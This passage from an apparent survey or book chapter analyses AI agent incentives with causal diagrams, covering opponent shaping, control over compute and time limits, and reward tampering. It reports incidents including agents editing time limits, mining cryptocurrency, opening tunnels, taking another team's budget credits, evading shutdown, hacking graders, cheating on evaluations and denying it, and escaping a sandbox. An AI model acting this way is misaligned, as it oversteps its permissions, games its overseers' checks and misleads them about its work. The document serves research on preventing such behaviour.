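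LOLA looks only one opponent update ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) called this myopic and extended the horizon to 100 games in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, or M-FOS. Before each game, their agent sees both players' latest policies and picks its own next policy. After the game, the opponent updates by its usual rule. Training raises the agent's total score over all 100 games, so the agent learns by trial and error how its choices affect the opponent and needs no formula for the opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average points per round were:

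| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner. Against M-FOS it did worse, scoring below the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between outright defection and something close to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response but gives the extortioner most of the benefit. The naive learner adjusted in steps too small to catch up. M-FOS could renew its influence whenever that raised its reward, unlike the agent in the rule above, which makes one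 sacrifice whose effect fades.

The result against LOLA depended on how Lu and colleagues trained the agent. They used two methods and reported the better score for each pairing. A genetic algorithm, which selects among random variations, produced the exploitation in the table. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced close to mutual cooperation, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02. The game, opponent, horizon and incentive were the same for both methods.

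Shaping can also harm both players when each tries to shape the other. In the game of chicken, a player gains 1 point by driving straight at an opponent who swerves, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA learners tended to go straight to make the opponent swerve. They gained an average of 0.94 points against naive learners but lost an average of 85.96 against each other.

### Shaping between language models

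These early experiments used small policies, some with only five numbers. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2, played five games of 20 rounds each. One copy, the opponent, updated after every game to raise its score in that game. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five games, to raise its total score, and it could see how often each outcome had occurred so far.

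The experiments used five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare alone is safer. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which only the shaper received its highest payoff from mutual cooperation. The payoffs here are positive, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1 point.

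| Game | Each player without shaping | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with changed payoffs | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper exploited its opponent in the first three games and cooperated in the last two, where its own best outcome required both players to cooperate. Its horizon and the kind of influence it had were the same throughout. A horizon of five games was enough for it to shape its opponent. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game but still trained it on one game at a time, it did not shape its opponent effectively, so the extra information alone was not enough. They tested only one small model, which could communicate only by choosing moves.

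In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) also let language models talk to each other. In one of their games, two players divide coins that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tried greedy. One model, trained against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, went along with this. The trained model exploited its opponent through the opponent's replies within each game. This did not require shaping, since the frozen opponent learned nothing from one game to the next.

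To get cooperation, Piche and colleagues adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action at time t according to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, γ discounts over time and β sets the strength of the added term. If things have gone well for the agent recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the opponent. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

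Models playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other averaged 2.96 points with this term and 1.0 without it. Piche and colleagues then froze a model trained this way and trained a new, self-interested model against it in the coin game. The new model learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by being greedy. However, 2 of 8 training runs still ended in greedy play, and training requires access to the other player's rewards.

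### When shaping leads to cooperation

One learning rule can produce both outcomes. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a rule found through training for updating a small policy between games. By the end of 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When DUOS used its final policy from the first game onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The sequence of changing policies, rather than the final policy alone, had therefore produced the learner's cooperation.

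By the end, DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in almost every round. This was partly because each copy received the average of the two scores in training games between copies, so neither gained anything by exploiting the other. M-FOS learned to cooperate with its copies without sharing scores, but Lu and colleagues had to start its training against naive learners and gradually phase in the copies.

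*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why self-interested shapers might cooperate. A shaper gains by extorting a naive learner, but it first has to make the learner more cooperative. When two shapers try this on each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation, and both can end up cooperating.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested these steps one at a time in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were small sequence models, the type of network behind language models, and could adapt to an opponent during a game without any change to their weights. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and respond to it. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against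 it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate, as long as they had to work out from the play who their opponent was. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who the opponent was, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

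In these experiments, the opponent adapts within a single game of 100 rounds. Even if each game is scored separately, the agent can therefore still raise its score by influencing how the opponent plays later in that game. Physically ending all influence at the end of the game would not prevent this either. This matters for language models because they also adapt to what they read during a conversation. A short episode prevents this kind of influence only if it ends before the opponent has adapted.

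Cooperation between players can also harm others. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum. One of the games was Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. Firms that cooperate in this game produce less and keep prices high, so they profit at their customers' expense.

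Shortening the horizon removes the reason to exploit a learning opponent, but it can also remove the reason to cooperate. An agent scored on a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma loses 1 point by cooperating and gains nothing in return, so it defects. A designer could instead score the agent on both players' payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried this in their coin game, and the agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, averaging 49.9 points per round. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6.

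## Computing power and running time

Many tasks have no opponent, but almost every task an AI system performs depends on the computer that runs it. More processors or more hours often lead to better answers, and a system switched off halfway through gives no answer. As before, a control incentive on these resources requires a chain of arrows from the agent's decision to the resource, and from there to the score.

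### When more time helps

Suppose an agent has to find a school timetable without clashes. It scores 1 if it finds one before its time runs out and 0 if it doesn't, and each hour of searching has a 50% chance of success. The time limit is one hour, but the limit is written in a settings file that the agent can edit. The main chain in the diagram is

edit to the file → time limit → hours of searching → timetable → score

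If the agent leaves the file alone, its expected score is 0.5. If it edits the file to raise the limit from one hour to three, its expected score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If it made the edit but the limit stayed at one hour, its expected score would still be 0.5, so the agent has an incentive to control the limit.

Extra processors can have the same effect, since three machines that split the search for an hour do as much as one machine in three hours. Avoiding shutdown can also raise the score. Suppose a technician plans to shut the machine down after 30 minutes, when the search has a 29% chance of having succeeded. An agent that could stop her would raise its expected score from 0.29 to 0.5. Once the agent has submitted a timetable, a shutdown no longer affects its score, so it no longer has this incentive to prevent one.

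A designer can remove the agent's incentive to control the time limit by enforcing the limit from a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The agent would still score higher with three hours, so the limit has a value of control, but no arrow leads from the agent's decision to the limit. The agent keeps an incentive to control how it spends its hour, which is harmless because its users want it to use the hour well.

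The incentive also disappears if more computing time can't improve the agent's score. If the school is so small that the agent can check every possible timetable in a minute, a longer limit doesn't change the score, even if the agent is free to edit the file. But under the definition, even a very small improvement creates an incentive. After ten hours of searching in the original example, there is still a chance of about 0.001 that the agent has found no timetable, and an eleventh hour would halve it. The agent therefore still has an incentive, although a tiny penalty for the edit would outweigh it. Tasks where the agent can't be certain of its answer are similar, because it could always spend more time checking.

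For some real tasks, the gain from extra resources is large. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two language models on 60 tasks of the kind people give to personal assistants. Persuasive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy for allocating resources while the agents ran raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

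In Su's model, the agent's owner allocates computing power before the agent acts, so the agent can't change the allocation during the task. Su proposes making later allocations depend on the agent's verified record, much as an employee's pay and promotion depend on past work. This would deliberately let the agent's work today affect its computing power tomorrow, and through that its score. The effect would matter only to an agent whose horizon extends past the current task, and Su treats lasting memory and a continuing identity as ways to extend that horizon. Such an agent gains from good work, but it may also gain from work that only looks good. In Su's model, an agent that earns a bonus for success always claims to have succeeded when nobody checks. Su accepts that such a design must also limit the agent's incentive to preserve itself.

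Designers sometimes want an agent to manage its own computing. *Organon* (2026) describes a research agent that can revise how its own search works. One task it worked on was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The agent's best result did not improve for 35 attempts, then improved after the agent began basing each follow-up attempt's computing allowance on that of the attempt it built on. Much as in the timetable example, the agent's decision can affect its score by changing its computing, but here the designers intended this. An incentive to control computing becomes a problem when the computing limit protects something the score leaves out, such as the owner's budget.

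### The AI Scientist's time limit

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and turn the results into papers. Its technical report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), describes experiments that ran past the researchers' time limit. In some cases, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

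Extending the time limit clearly served the assigned task, because an experiment that stops early may produce no results to write up in the paper. The researchers wanted the system to speed up the experiment instead. That would also have led to a finished paper, but the task itself gave the system no reason to prefer that approach.

It is harder to establish that the system edited the limit because it needed the time. The system ran on general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, which Sakana had not trained for this task. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the timeout, and a model could have learned to do the same from their code without considering the benefit of extra time.

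Two other incidents in the report had no obvious benefit for the task. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The second incident makes the first look more like careless programming than an attempt at self-replication, and the same carelessness could explain some of the edits to the time limit.

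The freedom to edit files also had benefits. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder for one group of experiments, and the system fixed this in every run that produced a paper. Forbidding all edits would have prevented these repairs. The report instead recommends strict sandboxing, which means running the system in a closed environment with limits on storage and internet access. If the time limit is enforced outside the sandbox, the system can still repair its own files but can't change the limit.

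### ROME and the cryptocurrency

ROME is a language model that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained to carry out software tasks using tools. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attack or a badly configured network. When the alarms continued, the team compared their times with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code.

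The model used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, though it was not prompted to do either. A reverse SSH tunnel is a connection from inside a network that can let an outside machine in past the firewall.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented ROME as a rogue agent. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", such as acquiring money and computing power, which would help with almost any other goal. On this reading, ROME resembles Omohundro's robot, which robs banks to get better at chess.

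The diagram of ROME's task doesn't support this reading. ROME's programming tasks came with tests that checked whether its code worked. Mining could have helped ROME pass them only if a path led from the mined coins to the test results, which would have required ROME to spend the coins on something useful before the episode ended. The report says that the behaviour was "not required for task completion", and that the mining diverted computing power away from training. ROME therefore used computing power on something unrelated to its task, whereas the AI Scientist was trying to get more running time for its task.

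This makes the mining weak evidence that the assigned tasks gave ROME an incentive to acquire resources. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects", but under the causal definitions, a variable an agent uses as a means is not a side effect. Under a related condition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its utility. So if ROME mined coins intentionally, it did so for some purpose other than passing the tests. An agent that cared about its success over many months might want coins because they outlast the episode, but ROME's training scored each episode separately and so gave it no direct reason to save for later ones.

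The tunnel is harder to classify. An agent without normal internet access might use a tunnel to download missing software, which could help its code pass a test. The report's judgement that the tasks didn't require the behaviour also applies to the tunnel, but the tunnel could still have been useful. Comparing test results with and without it would show whether it helped.

The incident is better evidence that a model training on ordinary tasks can take harmful actions that do not help with those tasks. Removing a path from the diagram does not protect against such actions. In this case, the firewall detected them. The team then built training examples that hid security hazards inside ordinary tasks, and paired the examples with solutions that avoided the hazards.

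### Changing whether the shortcut is useful

We have to guess at the reason for the behaviour in both incidents, because nobody varied whether the resource was useful to see the effect. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave language models a terminal and seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut.

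Four of the tasks involve computing power or continued operation. The model has to keep cloud services from being slowed when a budget runs short, submit a job to a busy computing cluster, save a training run before a cost control ends it, or finish an analysis before its virtual machine shuts down. In the budget task, the official procedure is to scale the services and ask for an extension. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

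Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded a shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1%, mostly by having a program check the state of the files and services. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The published differences between versions imply these counts:

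| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
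| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall figure of 5.1% is not a rate of rule-breaking, because 18 of the 86 shortcuts happened in versions that allowed them.

Making the shortcut necessary had the largest effect. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. The shortcut could already lead to success in the baseline, but models completed 98.9% of runs in which the official route was open, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chances, though it might save some effort. Blocking the official route made the shortcut the only way to succeed, which greatly strengthened the incentive without adding a new path. A designer therefore also needs to know how well the official route works. The size of the effect depends on these particular tasks, since the models also had to be capable of getting around the block.

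Comparing the two versions that allowed the shortcut is a more direct test of whether its usefulness mattered, because the rules were the same in both. Making the shortcut useless, which nearly removed its causal effect on the score, reduced the count from 17 to 1, a fall of 7.6 points. A model that took any resource within reach would have kept taking the shortcut, so the result suggests that usefulness to the task was part of the reason for taking it.

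However, the models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where it was the only way to succeed, so they were not simply maximizing task success. In one version of the budget task with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 faced the same shortfall, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later.

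Describing success as critical made no difference, which is a little surprising if models weigh success against the rules. With only 4 shortcuts in each of these versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The result is still consistent with Su's finding that extra resources changed performance but persuasive wording didn't.

Misunderstanding is another possible explanation for this behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on simple maths problems, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity probably explains fewer of the cases in *Instrumental Choices*. Three language models reviewed the records of the 86 runs and confirmed that in 83 of them the model took a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the official route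 first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules or limits. The models that opened a document had at least come across the relevant rule, though they may not have understood it.

A follow-up experiment tested ways of reducing the behaviour on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. When the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems, an explicit rule in the prompt and an approved tool for reporting the blockage each cut this to 4 of 18. Unlike the other two measures, the reporting tool gave the models an honest way to succeed, because a valid report counted as completing the task. With the tool, 14 of the 18 runs ended with an accepted report. The shortcut was still available, but the models had much less to gain by taking it. A designer who can't remove the path to a resource may still be able to give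 credit for an honest account of why the task can't be finished.

### What a model learns from its task

A task can create an incentive that a trained model doesn't respond to. One reason is that the model may never take the upstream variable into account. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two trials in which a coding agent accidentally ended its own session while trying to stop another program. The agent searched for running processes by name, and the search also matched its own process, whose command line contained the whole task prompt, including the names of scripts. The task gave the agent an incentive to keep its session alive, because it couldn't do any more work after the session ended, but the agent evidently overlooked the danger. An incentive can also stay hidden, meaning that the learning method would not teach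 the model to act on it.

A model may also have learned habits that usually raised its score in training, without pursuing the score itself. Suppose a model trained on slow programs learns to extend every time limit it encounters. It might then extend the limit on a task that takes a second, where extra time is useless. It might also ignore an unfamiliar way of getting more time that would help a great deal. We would expect a model pursuing the score to leave the limit alone in the first case and use the unfamiliar method in the second. A test has to vary how useful extra time is, because both models would extend the limit on a task where extra time helps.

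Finally, a model may have learned about an upstream variable in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Unlike a chess engine trained only on chess positions, a language model scored only on chess has already been trained on text about power cables, shutdowns and cryptocurrency. Narrowing its task doesn't remove what it learned. ROME could have learned in pretraining, rather than from its programming tasks, that people use graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and how they do it, though this doesn't explain why it acted on that information.

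If a task's incentives do shape a model's aims, they may do so through reinforcement learning, which directly reinforces whatever raises the score. Researchers disagree about how much new behavior it can add. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports an argument by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent but doesn't introduce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. In other experiments the survey covers, models developed new strategies after longer training with periodic resets. If Yue and colleagues are right, resource-seeking in a trained model mostly draws on patterns from pretraining, which reinforcement learning can make more or less common. The other experiments suggest that a task could teach a model ways of getting resources that it had never produced before.

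In 2025 He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and making copies of oneself. Another language model judges whether each response contains instrumental reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow the model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training.

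| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% in the final model. Alparslan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour in this setting. More than half of the early rise in the smaller model came before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't explain that part.

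The later fall makes sense because this form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. An answer to a maths problem normally can't affect whether anyone shuts the model down, so the diagram has no path from the answer, through a shutdown, to the reward. Training on such problems gives the model no incentive to learn to resist shutdown, although it may change how the model talks about shutdown.

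The numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that step, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, this limit may have ended more of their responses before any plan to evade shutdown appeared. The benchmark measures what models write, which may differ from what they do with a terminal.

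These results therefore don't settle what happens when a model trains on long tasks at a terminal, where more time or more processors may well raise the reward. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on such tasks, with a time limit that both could edit. Extra time would improve the first copy's results and have no effect on the second's. If only the first copy later extended time limits in new tasks, and did so mainly where extra time was useful, that would be good evidence that the incentive in its training had shaped its aims.

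## Graders, tests and reward functions

Extra computing time helps on some tasks, but every task needs a grader to turn the agent's work into a score. The grader may be a set of automated tests for a programming task, a program that reads a camera for a robot's task, or a person who rates answers for an assistant's task. The same work can earn a different score if the grader changes, so there is always a path from the grader to the score. The path extends back to the agent's decision if that decision can affect the grader. Shortening the episode doesn't remove the path from grader to score, because the grader has to do its work before the score is final.

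Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts addresses by postcode, and a file of tests checks the program on 20 lists. The agent can edit both files, so its diagram has two chains:

edits → program → test results → score

edits → test file → test results → score

The agent could write a program that sorts properly, write one that recognises the 20 lists and prints the expected answers, or change the test file so that any program passes. All three earn full marks. If the test file could not be changed, the proper program and the one with memorised answers would still pass, but the agent that relied on editing the tests would fail. Only that agent earned its marks by changing the grader. A better test would catch the memorised answers, but it would not stop an agent that can rewrite the test.

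### Changing the reward function or what it receives

In reinforcement learning, a reward function turns information about the world into the number that training tries to increase. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew causal influence diagrams of two ways to interfere with this process. An agent could change the function, or it could change the information that reaches the function. Users would like the agent to earn reward only by improving the state of the world, but the diagrams contain other routes as well:

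action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

action → sensors → information the function receives → reward

The running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong. It might, for example, give 1 point for each rock and deduct 1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares hold the function's settings, and the agent can flip a setting between +1 and −1 by stepping on its square.

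Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within reach, and only the final arrangement counts. The agent can earn 1 point by accepting the correction and bringing the diamond, 2 by avoiding the user and bringing the rocks, or 3 by flipping the diamond setting and bringing everything. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will flip the setting. Bringing everything without changing the reward function would earn only 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent has a control incentive on the function.

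In another version of the grid, the reward function correctly rewards diamonds but detects them through the agent's camera. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens and collect reward for diamonds that aren't there. It also needs the camera to navigate, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. It loses that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

Both kinds of interference are possible when a person does the grading. An assistant that hides a mistake changes what its user knows. It might also make the user easier to please over time, which would change the standard by which the user judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes this danger.

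AI systems often get undeserved reward without tampering. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated boat that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. The boat did what the score rewarded, and changed neither its reward function nor the function's input. A robotic claw came closer to tampering with the input when it hovered in front of a ball and fooled a human observer into thinking it had grabbed the ball.

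### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge future states by the reward function it has now. At step k, the agent takes the current function, $\Theta_k$, and predicts the states $S_t$ that each possible plan would lead to. It scores those states with $\Theta_k$ and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step it does the same with whatever function is then in place. An ordinary agent maximizes the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent the second:

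$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Changing only the subscript on Θ removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward. In the grid, flipping the diamond setting no longer increases the agent's reward, because the current function deducts a point for a diamond whatever the setting becomes later. The agent also cannot change the current function, because it was in place before the agent acted.

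A longer path survives:

action → later reward function → later actions → later states → reward by the current function

Changing the reward function changes what the agent does afterwards, no matter who makes the change. If the agent in the grid keeps its current function, it will bring two rocks, which are worth 2 under that function. If the user corrects the function, the agent will bring the diamond instead, which is worth −1 under the current function. The agent therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks. The remedy stops the agent from rewriting its reward function but gives it a reason to stop anyone else from doing so, even to fix a mistake. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals in this way.

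The remaining path runs through the agent's forecast of its own later actions, so a designer can remove it by making the agent plan as though its current reward function will govern everything it does later, although in fact it won't. The agent then expects two rocks and 2 points whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid her. Because she stands on its direct route, it crosses her square, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

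That good result depends partly on where the user is standing. This kind of agent accepts corrections but doesn't seek them or prepare for them. It may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. Unlike the agent that foresees changes, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. If the first reward function is likely to contain mistakes, an agent that plans without considering later changes looks safer.

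An agent could instead treat the user's real aim as fixed but unknown, and her feedback as evidence about it. It can't change the aim, and it gains from accurate evidence, so in the grid it would visit a trustworthy user as soon as possible. But it would disregard a correction it judged uninformative, and if its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong, it may disregard a useful correction. It might even interrogate the user by force to learn more.

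These results depend on further assumptions about the diagram, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function, and an agent may then gain by changing the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Evaluating plans with the current reward function also doesn't stop an agent from putting pictures on its camera lens, because that function rewards fake diamonds too. Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of the latest image. An agent that has stuck a picture to its lens can still predict that the goal area is empty. This approach requires a reward function that interprets the belief correctly, which is hard if the belief is the internal state of a neural network.

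### Rating an action the agent did not take

An agent that judges by its current reward function has to plan, using a model of the world and a reward function it can consult before it acts. Much training involves no such planning. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training method reinforces the action according to that reward. Uesato and colleagues looked for protection that would work in this setting.

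The method starts with approval: a supervisor rates how good each action is overall, including its long-term consequences. Training can then be myopic, increasing the rating of the current action and ignoring later ratings. This alone doesn't prevent tampering, because an action that corrupts the record of ratings also corrupts its own rating.

Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one of them, the supervisor rates the other, and training reinforces the one she rated. Suppose the policy picks useful work half the time and tampering the other half. The supervisor rates useful work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating recorded on that step.

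| Arrangement | Average recorded rating of work | Average recorded rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| She rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises every rating | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the middle row, tampering adds 5 points on average to the ratings of both actions, so work keeps its lead of 1. The general proof is short. Let k be the rated action, δ its true rating, c the corruption and π the policy. A standard method called policy gradient changes the policy, on average, by an amount proportional to

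$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last term splits into a product because the corruption depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1, so the corruption doesn't push the policy in any direction on average.

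The bottom row breaks the proof's assumption that tampering affects all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Decoupling still helps in the example if tampering is rare. When the policy tampers with probability p, the average recorded rating of tampering is 10p, so work still has the higher average as long as p is below 0.1. They suspect something similar holds more generally.

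They tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The positions of blocks in the room store the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks. These are the results for ordinary training and for the policy-gradient versions of approval:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
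| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain, so the decoupled agent did no worse than an agent without the incentive. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%.

Most of the fall from 78% came with the switch to approval, before decoupling was added. The myopic agents made no special effort to create chances to tamper, but they used the blocks they came across while collecting apples. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the short horizon alone, because the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards and so also gave better guidance.

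The penalty failed even though the detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off in 46% of episodes. A penalty leaves the agent still able to reach the grader and gives it a reason to evade the detector.

No one has yet shown that decoupled approval can work with human supervisors over the roughly 100 million steps that training took. People may also find it hard to rate an action whose results they never see.

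### How often current agents exploit their graders

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task under five prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with both the original prompt and a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. No prompt brought it below 70%, whereas small changes of wording nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra from consulting a chess engine. METR's description covers both kinds of behaviour, since exploiting a bug can leave the grader unchanged, while subverting the setup may alter it.

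In many of the cases since then, models found the answers to their tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. They mostly looked for answers online or in the evaluation's own files. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes on a programming benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cyber tasks in all five models it tested, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most would not admit it when asked.

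An agent that reads an answer key doesn't change the key or the grader. But if it has to break into a system to reach the key, it does control the upstream protection around the answers.

| Behaviour | Changes the grader? | Changes another upstream variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a program to the visible tests only | No | No |
| Looking up a published answer | No | No |
| Breaking into a protected system for answers | No | Yes, the system's access controls |
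| Altering the tests, the scoring program or the recorded result | Yes | Not necessarily |

Blocking the easy routes can push agents toward the methods lower in this table. In Kouremetis's audit, the sternest prompt cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the evaluation's infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents interfered with computers that had no part in their task, whether or not they ever changed the scorer.

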